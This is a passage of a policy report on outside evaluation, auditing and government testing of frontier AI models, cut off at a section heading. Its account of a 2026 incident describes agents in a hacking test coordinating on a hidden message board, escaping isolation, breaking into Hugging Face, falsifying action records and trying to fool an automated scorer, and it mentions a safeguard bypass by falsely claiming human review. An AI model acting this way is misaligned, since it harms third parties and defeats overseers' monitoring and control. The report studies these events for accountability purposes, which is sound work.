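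AL3 gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal activity, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information. An evaluator could train the model briefly on a dangerous task to see whether it then shows an ability it had seemed to lack. It could also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised the test. If the evaluator still found nothing, there would be fewer explanations other than that the model was safe. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level when a model is a step change from earlier ones, or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

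The time evaluators have matters at every level of access. Before a model's release, they may get no time with it, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. More time lets them design tests for that particular model and fix faults in the tests. It also lets them repeat a test with a worrying result before reporting it, which protects companies from false alarms.

By this standard, even generous access is usually still black-box. For the July index, labs reported the deepest access that any outside evaluator had received. The options included tools for further training and direct access to the model's internal activity or weights, but OpenAI and Meta chose the helpful-only model, and Google chose a model with its safety filters switched off. Those versions are much better than the public product for measuring dangerous abilities, but the evaluator still sees only what the model writes.

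Companies have reasons to be careful about the access they give outside evaluators. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. Someone who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries handle similar risks by giving auditors temporary accounts or having them read documents on site. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already invite evaluators in without being legally required to. This second argument is weaker, because companies that find limited access worthwhile might not feel the same about letting an outsider retrain their best model.

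The European Code requires "appropriate" access but does not define the word precisely. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. If so, a company could probably comply for most models without offering AL3.

### The companies' own account

The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, describes three functions of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming a company's own work, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or labour that the company lacks.

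Readers could easily mistake the last of these for an independent check. If a company hires biologists to help design its tests, their names may appear in the system card even though they never judged the card's conclusions. Some of the work on Meta's list, such as advice on threat modelling and experiment design, seems to be of this kind.

Confirmation would help readers of system cards most, because it checks whether the card is right. An outsider can repeat the company's tests, review their design or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion. The Forum explains that each method has weaknesses. Repeating tests is expensive, and models don't give the same answer every time. A reviewer who reads only a test's design won't notice mistakes in how it was run.

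Outside verification of companies' own tests also seems to be rare. The Future of Life Institute looked for cases in which a company had commissioned outside experts to verify its tests for dangerous capabilities and its interpretation of the results. It found no mention of this for the latest flagship model of any of the nine companies it graded.

The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal ones but don't replace them, and it lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessments should be. This reasonably describes current practice, but it also lets a company choose not to commission the check it is most likely to fail. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do these assessments well and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

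In May 2026, OpenAI published advice on outside testing in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which it hopes will inform standards. Its experience is valuable, but a company shouldn't have the final say on how others test it.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Companies might not respond even to a good evaluation. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examined how often they do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

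They then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard. They defined hazards using developers' own safety frameworks, which makes it harder for companies to call the standard unfair. Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

A company's response to a finding counted only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. There was some documented uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

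The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a company could have fixed a problem without announcing it or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. The study also relies on published reports. If an evaluator warns a company privately and the company corrects the fault before release, the evaluator may never publish anything, so the study could miss some of the best outcomes. However, the 25 documented responses show only that the companies described a fix, which might not have worked.

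Casper has also co-written papers that favour deeper outside access, including the one by Charnock and colleagues. Another team might have classified some findings differently, but a great many classifications would have to change to reverse a result of 154 out of 179. The study supports the fairly modest conclusion that the public usually can't tell whether a company did anything about a serious finding.

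Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to check the response. Even a simple rule might help, such as requiring a company to publish what it changed after each significant outside finding, or explain why it changed nothing.

### How an audit differs from a test

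Outside evaluators test the model, while auditors also check whether the company told the truth about its own tests and followed its own rules. Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model passed a hacking test and that a filter blocks dangerous requests. An evaluator might run another hacking test and try to get past the filter. An auditor could ask for the records of every run, including any the company left out of the card, and check whether staff had switched the filter off for certain customers.

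People often confuse outside testing with auditing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, explains that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with access to private information examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without being released. The auditors would look at internal deployment, protection against theft and how managers make decisions about safety, and would interview staff.

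The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The best current practice reaches AAL-1, which the paper recommends as a baseline for frontier AI. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and consider risks across the whole company.

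AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4, the top level, could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. An honest auditor today would therefore have to state in the report that a determined company could have deceived them.

An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A mature auditing system would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

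The incidents of 2026 strengthened the case for outside access to records. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Another test of the released models would not have solved this problem.

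### What California's auditing laws create

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires an AI company to hire one.

SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what criteria they have to meet and how they can lose it. A company may pay market rates to the organisation that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law states that companies can develop and operate AI systems without an audit.

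AB 1405 regulates auditors more generally. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit, which examines the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include an audit of whether a company had followed its SB 53 framework, but probably not an ordinary test of what a model can do.

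The auditor must give the company a report that describes the results, any deficiencies and possible remedies. The report must also describe the limits of the audit, including important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Neither law requires anyone to publish this report. The verification organisations created by SB 813 must report every year to the agency and the legislature, but only on matters such as their methods, governance and funding.

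Companies may still have a reason to buy an audit. Under SB 813, an audit carried out to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Customers may also ask for one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

The June version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write two standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a stricter one for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed the removal but still called the scheme premature. California will have a way to recognise expert auditors before it has a common standard for them to apply.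 The agency must hold working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

An Illinois bill, SB 315, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they had complied with their safety frameworks, according to a July summary by the Future of Life Institute. The auditor would see unredacted versions of what the company had published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so readers would at least learn whether the auditor thought it had substantially followed its framework.

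### What companies say they would accept

Some companies now support compulsory outside assessment. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was too early to know the right standards. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules, and it released a proposed framework for them, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes.

Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would read the unredacted versions of a company's system cards and latest risk report, use the company's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to relevant questions. In a published review, the evaluator would then say whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish any concerns, including about how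 the company behaved during the review.

These rights are much stronger than those Anthropic reported in the July index, where evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed their work. Anthropic may want every competitor to accept the same terms, which is a fair reason to prefer a law. But it could put the same rights into its own contracts without waiting for Congress.

On the day Newsom signed the California laws, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. In November, Amodei's plan for evaluators inside AI labs went further. These statements make it harder for the companies to argue that outside scrutiny is impractical, but they don't prevent a company from shortening an evaluator's access.

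### The comparison with financial auditing

Supporters of AI audits often point to finance, where companies routinely let outsiders examine confidential records. This shows that such access is possible, but financial auditing has also had serious failures. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors.

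Brundage and colleagues would give their proposed overseer of AI auditors similar powers, such as revoking an auditor's accreditation. They would also have auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

AB 1405 includes some of these protections. An auditor can't assess its own work, and it can't assign people to audit any part of a company that they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The law is weaker on auditors who go to work for a company they have audited. An earlier version banned them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier AI company,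 where the pay may be much higher, could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Capture could be a bigger problem in AI than in finance because there are so few clients. A large accounting firm audits hundreds of companies and can survive losing one. An auditor of frontier AI might have only five possible clients, and if it were hard on one, the others would notice. This pressure would be lower if the companies paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

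The lack of standards is harder to fix. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors can borrow much from existing practice on protecting computer systems from theft, but they have nothing comparable for loss of control. An auditor that certified a model as safe would therefore have no existing standard to support that opinion.

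## An outside investigation after an incident at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI knew that something had gone badly wrong and let three outsiders study what its models had done. This differed from most auditing, which looks for problems that a company hasn't noticed or admitted. The inquiry is a good test of outside scrutiny because the investigators described the terms they worked under, their methods and some of their own mistakes.

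### The incident and the two reports

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. It ran tens of thousands of copies as separate agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of them found a way to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials, source code and private data.

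Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it told the public a day later. By 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported, based on OpenAI's disclosures, that the agents had used a secret message board throughout May and June and that staff had not noticed for weeks.

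Two longer accounts came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and took part under a contract with METR.

### The terms

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which made six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for records. They eventually received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

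As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI set the period the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

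Because the investigation's scope was limited, the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The outside investigators also couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

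OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their report opens with a statement, similar to the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report, that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the exceptions the report notes. OpenAI also gave feedback on the drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone.

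### Were the records complete?

A company that chooses which records to hand over can mislead investigators even if every record is genuine. Wijk and colleagues found a simple way to check for this.

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later received about 200 more. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could find the agent that had written the message in only three cases, so the transcripts probably lacked most of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

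The investigators sent OpenAI a draft that warned readers about the gap. OpenAI responded by inviting them back and supplying 1,196 transcripts, which it chose by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They drew another 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action that had produced each of 93 messages and an agent that was probably responsible for six more. If those matches are right, agents outside the set wrote at most about 5% of the messages, with 95% confidence. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

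This check made a big difference to the findings. After the first visit, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. With fewer than 300 transcripts, they could not have identified the roughly 700 agents they eventually counted in the attack.

### What the public learned from the outsiders

The best-known finding is that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report gives no total. Both figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the transcripts for the investigators, but an error large enough to reduce 700 to a handful seems very unlikely.

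The two reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the models were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. Most agents had both motives, so OpenAI's explanation is more incomplete than wrong. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already knew how to produce them.

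The outside investigators also looked for agents that had considered telling a human what was happening. They found between three and six in the whole set, and none of them told a human. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join, but recognising this rarely changed what an agent did.

The reports seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified records of some of its actions. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it had observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It may have been describing different logs or earlier training runs. Neither report explains the difference, because the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication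 and checking it was outside the scope of their work. An explanation would be useful because OpenAI intends to rely more heavily on monitors that read such records.

### What only OpenAI could tell

OpenAI covered a much longer period and included some embarrassing facts. Agents left the first message on an improvised message board on 12 May. By about 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired and restricted the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

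One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May and another in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp its significance at the time. The investigators interviewed OpenAI researchers but could not look into why, because the company's handling of the incident was out of scope. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response and says it is still reviewing its processes.

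OpenAI also had data on training that the outsiders lacked. Its review found that the models had sometimes been rewarded during training for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that both behaviours had increased. OpenAI reported that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This supports the outsiders' view that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

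Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed some of its most reassuring claims. For example, OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly many agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI now understands that incident well, and a monitor has to detect the next one without that knowledge.

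### What stayed undisclosed

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators' report says only that OpenAI instructed each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned it that other approaches would fail. OpenAI also redacted various numbers and some details of how it had trained and used the research model, on the grounds that they were intellectual property. The investigators included more than 100 excerpts of agents' raw reasoning in their private report. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

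In September, The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported that two researchers had found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, the old German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in May. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and were searching the open web for signs of agents acting without permission. OpenAI had not disclosed the matter while it dealt with the Hugging Face incident. A few days after that report, Fortune published *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026).

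The August reports could therefore have given readers too narrow a picture. The outside investigators said clearly that they had not been able to ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which now seems to have been one of the most important questions.

### How independent the inquiry was

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation. He argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited an investigation in this way (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). Kahn also raises other questions, including why the outside investigators had only six days on site and could not use the model most responsible for the incident.

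The comparison is fair with respect to scope. A manufacturer contributes its knowledge to a crash investigation, but it does not decide which part of the flight the investigators may examine. OpenAI limited the outside investigation in roughly that way, excluding questions about its own conduct, among others.

The investigators' own account contains better evidence for the critics than any outside complaint. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that concern.

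The investigators are just as frank about their methods. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

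Kahn takes Greenblatt's complaints about this analysis as a warning about OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models. The warning is reasonable, although flagging one suspicious agent is easier than reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several days.

Several facts count in OpenAI's favor. As Platformer pointed out, no law required the company to publish so much detail, and it chose to let the outside investigators in. It extended their visit twice, and the second extension exposed the true scale of the attack. It also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models and gave them transcripts that it said were unredacted. The published report contradicts OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, which suggests that the company did not use its power over the text to impose its own version.

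Readers can also check some of the reasoning, because the report quotes agents directly, explains how the investigators reached their main figures and says which parts they did not have time to verify. This provides some of the openness that Cotra later called for, but readers don't have the transcripts, so they can't tell whether the published excerpts are typical.

### Terms for a better inquiry

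On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what it wanted from such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would ask what drove the behaviour, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

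The table compares the access METR proposed with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
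| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested experiments in which the company removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These would probably be expensive, and a company might allow them only after the worst incidents.

Investigators' lack of access to the model is the most important gap to close. OpenAI was right to restrict access to a model that had just led an attack on another company. But without running it, nobody can find out whether it would do the same thing, or something worse, with different instructions. A company could keep one copy on an isolated system that investigators may use under supervision. It would have to plan this in advance, because in the first days of an emergency its staff will understandably want to shut everything down.

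A starting period and a list of questions are useful, but investigators also need to be able to extend both if, for example, the records show that the behaviour began two months earlier. For the analysis, they could use a model from a different company, which would be less likely to have the same blind spots as the model under investigation. OpenAI would have to agree to let a competitor's model read its transcripts, or provide a way to run one on its own computers.

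A thorough investigation would have taken much longer, and the public and other companies needed some facts quickly. METR would therefore begin with a narrower inquiry that establishes the basic facts. By that standard, the August report was a good first stage, but no outside group appears to have announced a second one.

Nobody could investigate every incident in such depth. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases in which agents at several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If outsiders could see a company's full log of incidents, they could help choose which ones to examine. At present the company makes that choice, and OpenAI invited investigators only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

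Kahn concludes that a regulator should have the power to investigate and to compel companies to hand over evidence. Investigators would then not have to worry about being invited back, but legal power doesn't guarantee cooperation. OpenAI gave the invited researchers more than a thousand transcripts, whereas California's Attorney General complains that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material. Companies are more guarded with someone who may sue them. American aviation deals with this by having one agency investigate crashes and another enforce the rules, and AI investigation and enforcement could be separated in the same way.

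## Government testing and its unpublished results

A government can test a model with knowledge that private evaluators rarely have, such as classified details of how weapons work or how foreign hackers operate. The United States and Britain each have a small expert body that tests frontier models before release. The British body publishes some of its findings, but the American one reportedly stopped publishing in June 2026, just as the White House was gaining a say over when companies could release their models.

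### How the American centre gets its models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements with five companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding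 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Companies often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing on classified systems. Some of this work has led to weaknesses being fixed. For example, the centre's earlier tests showed that people could get around Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already done a review, and Anthropic fixed the problem, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

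It is much less clear what CAISI may publish about a company's model. When NIST announced the new agreements, it said they would support information-sharing, help companies improve their products and keep the government informed, but it did not mention informing the public. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

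A company can include CAISI's findings in its system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. But Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or the companies may have left its findings out.

### The halt in June

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Journal cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

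Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In the letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI for revealing serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Businesses could use those findings to avoid unsafe products. Budd also argued that published findings help other researchers and the people who design tests.

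DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission. Publishing a finding about an American company's unreleased model is harder, because the company could then refuse to share its next one. If CAISI resumed publishing only on Chinese models, Americans would learn little about the models they are most likely to use.

The pause was still in place five months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, states that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the explanation given to the Journal was less convincing, because the order's main deadlines had passed in August.

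### The executive order and the framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, does not name CAISI and contains no instruction for it to stop publishing. The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, 60 days to complete two tasks, on which they only have to consult the Commerce Department.

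One task was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The other was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", and then choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

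The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It does not mention publishing the framework or any test results. The White House completed the framework on time, at the start of August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

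In a proposed order filed the same day, Protect Democracy asked the court to make the government finish its search by 15 September and hand over whatever the law didn't exempt by the end of that month. The government soon produced 132 pages, but they revealed almost nothing. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, who described the framework as "very partly" revealed (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

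The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all the defendants. It declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, gives the fullest account of the office's letter in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

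The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
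| 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate any part of the records for release. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments yet.

The government's reasons for withholding these records vary in strength. The 28 messages identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and the government says it took the names from companies' confidential customer lists. Few companies would share such lists if they expected to see them published. National security could also justify withholding much of the framework if, for instance, it shows how the NSA measures hacking ability. The claim of privilege for internal deliberations seems weaker, at least for the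 framework, because that privilege generally protects advice given before a decision, not the policy the government adopts.

The index also inadvertently shows that the government was approving partners before its rules were complete. The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6. The index doesn't name the company that received the message.

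### Who the testers answer to

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of concerns about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

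Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argued that the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could test more models thoroughly and still be unable to tell anyone about a result that embarrassed a company the White House liked. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

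Control over other parts of the system is also becoming concentrated. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would temporarily run the office that had withheld the framework, in addition to his intelligence and AI duties.

Published results would make this arrangement easier to trust. If CAISI normally published a summary after each test, outsiders could notice when a summary was missing or when the conclusions suddenly became softer. While it publishes nothing, outsiders can't distinguish political interference from honest caution.

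### When a voluntary test can hold up a release

Ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide, days after its release. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, a jailbreak found by another company prompted the controls, rather than a systematic evaluation. The company had alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had made the model safe.

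CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. The government's best technical evidence may therefore have mattered less than access to senior officials.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

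The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Although the Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that a president can now decide, without published rules, which companies may release a model and who gets it first.

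The word "licensing" makes the system sound better than it is in one respect. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, see how long a decision should take and appeal a refusal. A developer of a covered model may have none of these protections, or may have all of them in a document the public cannot read.

Keeping a test result secret deprives the public of information, but if the result is only advice, the company still makes its own decision and has to answer for it. A result that can delay a release can also shift a great deal of money from one company to its rivals, so outsiders would need to know whether companies with similar results were treated similarly. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5, faced no comparable order, and asks whether the government was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute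 with the Pentagon. Answering that would require seeing the reasons for both decisions.

Secrecy can hide leniency as well as unfair punishment. Customers may assume that a model is safe because the government allowed its release, even if officials ran only a hacking test or overruled a worried evaluator. Early access could also be abused. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that treats one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the government has withheld the records that could rule it out.

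### The case for confidentiality and for a voluntary system

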